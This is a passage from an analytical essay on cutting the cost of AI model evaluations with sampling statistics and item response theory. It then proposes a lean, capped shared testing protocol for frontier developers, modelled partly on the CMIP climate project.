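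## Comparing models with fewer test items

A shorter test mainly saves computing, the burden developers seem to mind least, but it also finishes sooner and gives experts fewer results to check. The number of tasks needed depends on the test's purpose. Twenty are often enough to tell which of two models is better at programming, but a thousand may be too few to rule out a rare dangerous behaviour.

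### The error from a small sample

An item is one question or task in a test. If a model passes a share p of n items drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 items and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the pass rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

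Comparing two models brings in a second error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error of the difference = √(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)

where A and B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results on the same items. If the results are independent, as when each model gets different items, r is zero. If both get the same items, r is usually positive, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The table assumes that both models pass about half of the items.

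| Items per model | One model's score | Difference, independent results | Difference, same items and r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |

A standard error of 2.5 points on the difference therefore takes 800 items in the first case and 400 in the second. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score, which implies a correlation of 0.5. Giving both models the same items thus halves the test without losing precision.

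Even 400 shared items reveal only fairly large differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of items is

n = 7.85 × V ÷ d²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. Miller's example needs 969 items to detect 3 points, but it assumes that a model would always get the same score on the same item. With one pass-or-fail attempt per item and the values in the table, V is 0.25 and the answer is about 2,180. With 400 items, the smallest difference that a test would reliably detect is 7 points.

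Repeating each item averages out random variation in a model's answers. In another of Miller's examples, trying each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference between models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Trying 1,980 different questions once each would take the same number of attempts and reduce it to 4.2. New items are therefore better when computing is the limit, but repeats make sense when items are scarce, as with secret tasks that experts have to write.

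These formulas also assume the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gave, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Other errors come from the wording of prompts or from an AI judge, and adding items does not necessarily reduce them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

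### Item response theory and adaptive testing

An item that every model passes does not help to separate them. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model an ability θ:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The higher the item's discrimination, the more steeply that chance rises with ability. When discrimination is near zero, strong models fail the item almost as often as weak ones, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Researchers estimate discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from earlier models' results on the full test, a step called calibration.

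If P is the chance of passing, the item's information about the model's ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when it discriminates well and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail it. In adaptive testing, a program re-estimates the model's ability after every result, then runs the remaining item that gives the most information at that estimate.

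Suppose a test has four items, and earlier models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A new model's estimated ability starts at 0.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | already run |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D | 1.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The program runs item B first. If the model fails B, its estimated ability falls to −0.40 and the easy item A comes next. If the model passes B, the estimate rises to 0.40 and the hard item D comes next. At that point D gives about six times as much information as item C, so C is hardly worth running. Passing D raises the estimate to 1.35, while failing it lowers the estimate only to 0.27, because the model was likely to fail such a hard item anyway.

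The program can also estimate the score on the whole test. After the model passes B and D, its predicted chance of passing is 99.7% for A and 66% for C, so its estimated score on all four items is 91%.

### Shortened question-and-answer tests

Two early projects used this theory to choose fixed short versions of popular benchmarks. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used results from 395 models, three quarters of them for calibration and the rest for testing. It sorted the roughly 14,000 exam questions in the MMLU benchmark into 100 groups with similar properties and kept one from each. The short test estimated the full score to within about 2 points on average. In a check on 99 models, the error exceeded 4 points for only one, an extremely weak model.

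Random sampling alone could have achieved most of the reduction from 14,000 questions to 100. At a 50% pass rate, 100 random questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and 400 by about 2. The careful selection therefore replaced about 400 random questions with 100.

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to cut six benchmarks from a combined 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number. Scores estimated from the remaining items were typically off by 1.24 points on each benchmark and 0.58 points on the total.

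Both of these methods give every model the same items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested adaptive selection, which can give different models different items. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 stages of training each. To check whether a short test measured a general skill, they used each model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table gives the average error of these predictions, in rank positions.

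| Items | Random items, plain score | Random items, ability score | Adaptive items, ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive items did slightly better than 500 random ones with a plain score. Most of the gain came from the scoring method, which also works on a fixed set of items. Adaptive selection mainly made the results steadier from one stage of training to the next, but it also avoided faulty items. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

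An adaptive test can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. For one model, Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Most of the six models had only around 7 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to frontier models.

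### Agent tasks

Shortening tests of AI agents saves more, because a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, but these tests also have fewer items to choose from. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) predicted each system's full score from a few tasks, using public results from 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks). For each prediction, they excluded from the calibration all systems built on the same model family as the one being predicted. The table gives the average error in points.

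| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks, guessing the average of earlier systems | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| 20 random tasks, plain pass rate | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 random tasks, item response theory | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 adaptive tasks, item response theory | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 20 adaptive tasks, item response theory | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Johnson and Helm assume a cost of $2 per task, so 20 tasks cost $40 and all 500 repair tasks cost $1,000. But the raw pass rate from an adaptive test is misleading, because the program picks tasks that the system has about an even chance of passing. On Terminal-Bench, the raw rate from 20 tasks was off by 13.2 points, almost as much as guessing.

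Johnson and Helm also used the record of how each system had worked on a task. An AI model summarised the record, and a program compared it with those of earlier systems. When two systems were at least 5 points apart on SWE-bench, this method picked the better one 88% of the time from one task each, compared with 69% when using only pass or fail results. With five tasks each, all the methods were right more than 90% of the time. Developers may not welcome this use of the records. One provider banned the researchers' account and accused them of trying to copy its models' reasoning.

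A much simpler rule is to keep only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents passed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports that this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. Rankings on the remaining tasks correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 on average and never below 0.87, while the correlation for random sets of the same size fell as low as 0.54. Predictions of the scores were much less reliable. The rule also needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and it failed on a science benchmark where only four of 65 tasks were in the range.

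*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing tasks purely for how informative they are tends to pick ones that are too hard and too similar, and makes the estimated score less accurate. Its method therefore takes the most informative tasks from each level of difficulty.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how well an agent will perform before testing it. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated the contribution of each and tested 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified. Before an agent had attempted any task, their estimate was as accurate as the result of about ten random tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting with the estimate no longer helped. The method also needs earlier results for both the model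 and the scaffold, so it can't help a developer with an entirely new model.

### New models and old calibrations

Calibrating on weaker models can be worse than not calibrating. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) calibrated several methods on the bottom 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the top 30%. With a tenth of the items, all but one did worse than the plain average on a random sample. The exception did poorly in the ordinary case, where the calibration and test models were similarly strong.

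Maia Polo and colleagues had got good results when they calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones. The two findings are compatible, because most new models on a public leaderboard are no stronger than the best older ones. Their method also lost less accuracy than most in the harsher test. But the harsher test is more relevant to a frontier developer, whose next model is usually meant to be stronger than all the models used for calibration. CMIP7's core list of climate variables has a similar weakness, because past use largely determined it.

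Calibration cannot rank tasks that no model has solved. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such tasks get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these tasks, and then has no good basis for choosing among them or for estimating the model's ability from the results.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) sorted 84 models by release date and predicted the newest third's scores on whole benchmarks from a few known ones. The predictions were better when the calibration data included more recent models, so some new models still have to run the full test. Including a random sample of items in a short test also helps check the calibration, because the sample's plain average doesn't depend on it. If that average differs greatly from the adaptive estimate, the calibration is probably out of date.

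### Rare dangerous behaviour

Suppose a model behaves safely in all of n trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3%. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, which cost $15,000 at $5 a trial and $600,000 at $200. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests could fail 1,000 times a day if it handled a million such requests daily.

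Comparing two models takes even more trials. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 independent trials of each model, with the same 80% chance of detection as before. Adaptive testing can't reduce that number much, because a trial that almost always ends the same way gives almost no information.

The bound also depends on the choice of trials and on the judge. Three thousand runs of one prompt give a bound for that prompt only. If an AI judge misses a fifth of the failures, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to 3.75 ÷ n.

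Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer trials than showing that it rarely succeeds. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Similarly, one confirmed success at a sufficiently dangerous task can show that the model has the ability, so testing can stop. If the model keeps failing, evaluators have to run all the trials, and they learn only that success is probably rare under those conditions.

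### Leaks and saturation

A given number of leaked items inflates a score more on a short test. Suppose a model would normally pass half of the items but has seen the answers to ten of them. Its score rises from 50% to about 55% on a test of 100 items, but only to 50.5% on a test of 1,000.

Adaptive selection does not solve this. The method of Hofmann and colleagues always starts with the same item and then gives models of similar ability many of the same items, so competing frontier models could all face the same few dozen tasks. Choosing randomly among similarly informative items would spread exposure over more items, but it requires a large pool of secret items. A short test therefore reduces the number of attempts, but not necessarily the work of writing items.

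A fixed set also becomes less useful as models improve. When a model passes 95 of 100 items, the standard error is only 2.2 points, but the ranking of the top models depends on a few failures, some of which may be due to faulty items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that records of the models' attempts can still help compare them. AI judges compared the records of two models at a time, and their verdicts predicted capability consistently well in coding and cybersecurity but less reliably in maths and science. Judges calibrated on older models also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

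### Where to cut

Tests that rank models on ordinary skills can be shortened the most. Once a test has an up-to-date calibration, 20 to 100 well-chosen items are probably enough to place a model among others of similar strength. A test this short suits routine updates and the repeated tests that developers run during training.

A test of whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold can be short only if the model's pass rate is far from that threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that passes 70 of 100 randomly chosen items is more than four standard errors above it. A model with a true pass rate of 53% would need about 1,070 items just for the 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. Evaluators could start with 100 items and add more only if the result is close, provided they set the rule for adding items in advance and account for the higher chance of a false positive from checking the result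 more than once.

The hardest tasks should stay in a safety evaluation, even though the methods for ranking models tend to drop them. Under the 30-to-70% rule, a cyberattack that no earlier model could carry out would be among the first tasks dropped. It doesn't help rank existing models, but it may be the only task that reveals a dangerous new ability. Cutting trials for rare failures also weakens the claim they support, because a tenth of the trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is ten times as high.

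## Putting together a lean shared protocol for frontier AI

A shared protocol can grow too large even if every test in it is short. CMIP6 became heavy because its organisers kept accepting experiments, most of which were reasonable on their own. The designers of a lean protocol have to consider the total load before individual tests.

### What others have proposed

Several groups want common standards for frontier AI, but none seems to have published a list of tests that every developer would run. The largest industry plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the 
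plan is modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, so the companies are copying only part of the arrangement.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic, which wants slower development, is currently ahead. In a shared protocol, the leading developers could choose tests that their own models pass or that smaller rivals can't afford to run.

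In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said where the first threshold lies or what evidence would pass the check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as amounting to no limits. That is harsh for a first draft, but nobody can estimate the burden of a protocol without those details.

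Governments have worked more on how to test than on what to test. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and members have held three joint testing exercises. According to the AI Security Institute, the latest was meant to develop common practices for testing AI agents. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers outside evaluators guidance, much of which would also help the organisers of a shared protocol.

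### Set a ceiling first

The organisers would first set limits on the staff days, calendar days and dollars of computing that a developer has to spend on one model. They need all three limits because a developer can save calendar days by assigning more people and save staff days by using more computing. Developers seem to mind the computing load least, so its limit can be fairly loose.

Setting a ceiling on the total burden before choosing tests makes the people who propose them argue with one another about which are worth more. Any ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and could exclude the one test that would have revealed a dangerous ability, which is a reason to choose the tests that matter first and add up the burden afterwards. But CMIP has worked that way, and the consultation on the Fast Track showed that a list is hard to cut once it exists.

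The comparison with CMIP is weakest for delays, because a climate centre that finishes late may miss an IPCC deadline, while a developer that finishes late may lose customers to a competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps by Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. One of them, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Tests that fit into those ten working days would add little delay to that research. However, other developers may not have made the same promise, and a model may still change between the end of the two weeks and its release.

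### Pick the required core

The International Network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before choosing tests. A shared core only has to show whether a new model needs closer examination before release and how it compares with other models.

CMIP limited the extra work its core required by choosing simulations that centres run anyway. Organisers of an AI protocol could likewise start with tests that most developers already use, but AI tests stop being useful much sooner than a simulation of the climate since 1850. Developers may have trained on the questions, and the best models may all score near 100%. The network warns about both problems in its guidance. A sensible compromise is to keep the familiar formats and software but use new, secret test items.

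The organisers also have to decide how much to standardise. The network recommends identical scoring for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Unlike a climate centre, which wants its model to perform well, a developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and careless prompting is an easy way to get one. Someone outside the company should therefore check the set-up.

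Automatic scoring saves staff time, but the network warns that it draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. It recommends comparing a sample of the automatic scores with human judgements. Its guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or trials with human participants, and a core of only automatic tests would miss what those two methods can find. The organisers could score most items automatically and have people read the records of a smaller number of hard ones.

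### Admit optional modules

Anyone who proposes a module should name the person or organisation that will use the result, the decision it will inform, and the result that would change that decision. For example, "The national cyber agency will ask for restricted access if the model completes any of these attacks" is specific enough to check later, while "understanding cyber risk" is too vague. The proposal should also estimate the staff days needed and set an expiry date for the module, after which it is dropped unless someone renews it.

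Open submissions have advantages, since outsiders may notice a new danger before the developers do, and a small research group may not have the staff to write a detailed proposal. However, CMIP7 shows that stated purposes do little by themselves to limit a list. Its Opportunities gave a use for every variable, yet the data request barely shrank, because most people can think of a use for more data. The organisers therefore need the ceiling as well as the statement of purpose.

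Each module should also have a minimum number of participants. CMIP6's threshold of about eight would be far too high for frontier AI because so few companies are eligible, but users learn very little about how models compare from a module with fewer than three participants.

Some modules have to stay partly secret. A government may not want to publish the threshold at which it would act, and nobody should publish a set of tasks on making a biological weapon. A small group with the necessary clearance could review such a module's purpose and the work it requires, and the organisers could publish only its subject and the number of staff days it takes.

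### Decide who runs the tests and who pays

Climate centres run their own simulations, which works because they publish the output for anyone to check. An AI developer has more to gain from a flattering result than a climate centre does, and some records, such as those of a successful cyberattack, are too dangerous to publish. Both are reasons to use outside evaluators, though this takes up more of the developer's staff time.

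OpenAI used an intermediate arrangement before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. It tested whether an attacker could retrain the models to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results, and that their comments led to changes in the final procedure. In a shared protocol, the developer could run the ordinary items itself with common software, while outsiders run the hard items and inspect a sample of the rest.

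OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. But the company also reviews and approves what they publish, so an assessor that wants more work has reason to stay on good terms. A pooled fund would weaken this incentive, because no single developer would be paying its own assessor. FINRA is funded this way, through fees on the firms it supervises. Government funding would be more independent still, but budgets can change from year to year.

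CMIP's experience suggests that the pool should first pay the people who write and maintain the test items. Dunne and colleagues report that neither the forcings providers nor the centres have structural funding, and that both depend on national budgets with differing priorities. The forcings also kept arriving late. Secret test items have a similar role, since nobody can start without them.

### Freeze each version

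The organisers could publish two versions of the protocol a year and freeze each one eight weeks before it takes effect. A developer would use the version in force on the day it starts testing, even if its model's release slips. This rule matters because developers, unlike climate centres, don't share a deadline, and they may not want to reveal their launch dates.

The main argument against a freeze is that errors stay in, as the ozone error in CMIP7 would have. An AI test is easier to repair than a climate dataset because its items are mostly separate. If ten of 400 items are faulty, the organisers can drop them from every developer's score without rerunning the test, and the standard error rises by only about 1%. A fault in the shared software could still require a rerun, so a few developers should try each version before the freeze.

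A freeze also delays the response to a new danger. The organisers could offer an urgent test immediately as an optional module and consider adding it to the core in the next version. They should also keep old versions available. Dunne and colleagues promise to do this for the CMIP7 protocol and to record the differences between versions.

### Define which changes require a rerun

CMIP6 had a clear rule that centres repeat the core for every new configuration. Centres could manage this because they develop new models over several years. AI developers change their models every few months, with smaller updates in between, so the same rule could keep them testing almost continuously.

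The alternative is to let the developer judge whether a change is important. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework for California and the EU requires an update if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. This covers the right cases, but "materially" can be interpreted in many ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* itself applies to models the company has released and to some it uses only internally. A shared protocol would also have to specify whether it covers internal use.

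Fixed triggers for a full rerun are easier for outsiders to verify. They could include a new training run from scratch, access to a new kind of tool, or the removal of a safeguard. A developer might design its updates to stay just short of these triggers, so every other update should get a short check of 20 to 100 items. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the update should get a full rerun.

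Suppose a developer releases two new models and six updates a year, and that a full run takes 100 staff days and a short check takes five. Testing every release in full would take 800 staff days a year. Doing full runs only for new models and short checks for updates would take 230. For a company with 30 researchers who each work 240 days a year, this would reduce testing from 11% of their time to 3%.

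### Retire a test whenever one is added

OpenAI's statement on democratic governance recommends agreeing on basic safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. That is reasonable, but if strengthening always means adding, the core will grow at every revision. The organisers should therefore remove as much work as they add.

The protocol's designers should measure its burden in staff days, because the number of tests is a poor guide to the work involved. Replacing a multiple-choice test with a week-long cyber exercise adds a lot of work but leaves the number of tests unchanged. Conversely, CMIP7's core has more experiments than CMIP6's but probably needs about as much computing.

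A strict exchange has an obvious weakness, because finding a new danger does not remove the old one. If both tests are important, the organisers can shorten the old one to make room. They can also raise the ceiling openly at the next revision, without lengthening either test, but this should be rare.

The need to compare results over time is another reason for caution. AI tests have to change more often than the DECK, but if the organisers replace 100 of the 400 core items in each version, the other 300 can still be used to compare it with the previous one. They could publish the retired items, except the dangerous ones, so that outsiders can check whether the old test was any good.

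### The cost for a large and a small developer

Suppose the ceiling is 100 staff days, 20 working days and $120,000 of computing per model. The core has 300 ordinary items at $5 an attempt and 100 hard ones at $200, with three attempts at each. There are two optional modules:

- The first has 50 long cyberattack tasks, also with three attempts each. A national cyber agency will use it to decide whether to ask for restricted access.
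- The second has 3,000 trials of whether an agent stays within its authorised task. Companies that use the model will decide from the result whether a person must approve each action.

Staff cost $1,500 a day, as in the earlier illustration. The staff days are assumptions, and they include helping outside evaluators.

| | Attempts | Computing | Staff days | Staff cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
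| Core | 1,200 | $64,500 | 60 | $90,000 | $154,500 |
| Cyberattack module | 150 | $30,000 | 20 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Authorised-task module | 3,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Total | 4,350 | $109,500 | 100 | $150,000 | $259,500 |

The large developer has 1,000 researchers and assigns ten people. The small one has 30 and can spare three. For simplicity, this example assumes that each task takes the same amount of staff time at both developers and that each can divide the work evenly among its people.

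| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Working days for the core | 6 | 20 |
| Working days for the core and both modules | 10 | 34 |
| Core as a share of one month's research staff time | 0.3% | 10% |
| Core and modules as a share of the same | 0.5% | 17% |

The large developer can finish everything in ten working days, which would fit into a 14-day pause like Anthropic's. The small developer can barely complete the core within the 20-day limit. If it also ran both modules before release, it would need almost three more weeks. In this example the modules have to be truly optional, or the small developer can't take part on time.

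The two companies would also worry about different costs. Suppose the large developer earns $100 million a day and the small one $100,000, and each loses a tenth of that for every day its release is delayed. A five-day delay would cost the large developer $50 million, about 190 times its bill for staff and computing. It would cost the small developer $50,000, a third of its bill for the core. The large developer would therefore gain far more from a shorter delay than from any saving on test items, while the small one would gain more from help with staff and money.

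These figures exclude the cost of writing the items. If the organisers replace 100 items twice a year, and each new item takes an expert five days at $1,500 a day, the yearly cost is $1.5 million. If five large and five small developers split this equally, each would pay $150,000, about 0.4% of a small developer's annual revenue. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each small developer would pay about $300 and each large one almost $300,000.

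### Five groups each add a module

Now five outside groups each propose one module, and each module needs $30,000 of computing and 20 staff days, the same as the cyberattack module. No single request looks excessive, since each would take the large developer two more working days.

| | Core and two modules | Core and seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $109,500 | $259,500 |
| Staff days | 100 | 200 |
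| Total cost | $259,500 | $559,500 |
| Working days, large developer | 10 | 20 |
| Working days, small developer | 34 | 67 |

The total burden more than doubles, and the protocol now exceeds the ceilings on staff days and computing. The large developer could still finish within 20 working days, so it might run everything and advertise that it did. The small developer would need more than three months. This is roughly how the burden grew in CMIP6.

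The ceiling has to limit how many modules are listed as well as how many each developer runs. If all seven modules were listed and each of the five large developers chose two, there would be ten results, an average of fewer than 1.5 per module. If each module needs at least three participants, ten results can support at most three modules. At least four of the seven would therefore have to wait or replace something already included.

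The organisers could also make proposers pay. At $60,000 per developer, a module that five developers run would cost its proposer $300,000. That would discourage casual requests but also favour rich proposers over those with better ideas. A cheaper test of commitment is to require each proposing group to run its module on a publicly available model first and report how many staff days it took.

### Signs that the protocol is failing

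| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Optional parts become expected | Regulators, customers or journalists treat a declined module as a missing result |
| The core grows | A new version needs more staff days than the last one, even if it has no more tests |
| Participants skip the same module | Fewer than three developers complete it in two versions running |
| The core is too thin | Officials and evaluators order the same further tests whatever the core shows |
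| Late material forces reruns | More than about 5% of attempts have to be repeated because the test changed |

The first failure is the hardest to detect, because high participation can also mean that a module is useful and easy to run. Every centre in CMIP7 planned to run the optional projections, and most probably wanted to. The organisers could ask developers in confidence whether they would have declined a module if their competitors had. If most say yes, the organisers should either treat the module as part of the core and count all the work it requires, or stop publishing who ran it.

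If every developer skips a module, it may take too much staff time, in which case the organisers should shorten or drop it. But developers may also skip it because they expect an embarrassing result, and then it may belong in the core. To find out which, an outside evaluator could run the module on a few models that are already public. If the results are alarming and the work was modest, staff time was probably not why developers skipped it.

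The remedies for a growing core and a thin one conflict, so the organisers should fix a thin core by replacing a less useful test with a better one. If they can't find a test to replace and officials still order the same extra tests every time, the ceiling on the core is too low.

### A cheap claim of safety

The strongest objection to a small protocol is that it would let developers claim safety cheaply. In the example, a company could spend about $155,000 on the core and then announce that its model had passed the industry's common safety test. Most customers and politicians would not know how little the test covered. Even if the model failed all 100 hard items, it might still complete up to about 3% of similar tasks, and dangers outside the core would remain untested. A government under pressure to reduce regulation might accept the core in place of more demanding tests.

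The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by frontier developers, already describes outside testing partly in these terms, writing that third-party assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". They can do that, but a developer that mainly wants confirmation has little reason to ask for a harder test.

The core sets the minimum that every developer must do, and a good result does not show that a model is safe. Bad results are more useful, since a single success at a dangerous task justifies a closer look. A developer would still have to do its own testing and meet its legal duties. OpenAI has described the more ambitious goal of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, and the core could contribute only a small part of one. Nor can any set of test items replace the audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in which outsiders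 with deep access to non-public information would also examine a company's practices and verify its safety claims.

CMIP gives this reply only limited support. Few people would take a completed DECK as proof that a climate model is accurate, but climate centres don't sell their models to the public. An AI company has a commercial reason to present meeting a minimum standard as proof of safety, so the organisers would need rules to prevent it. They could publish scores with margins of error and no overall pass mark, list the dangers the core does not test, and remove any developer that advertises its result that way.

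Even with such rules, the reply holds only if the core adds to other testing rather than replacing it. If developers cut their own evaluations after joining, or governments waive stricter requirements for developers that join, the objection is right. The organisers could check this by recording how many staff days each developer spends on all its safety testing before the protocol starts and again a year later.
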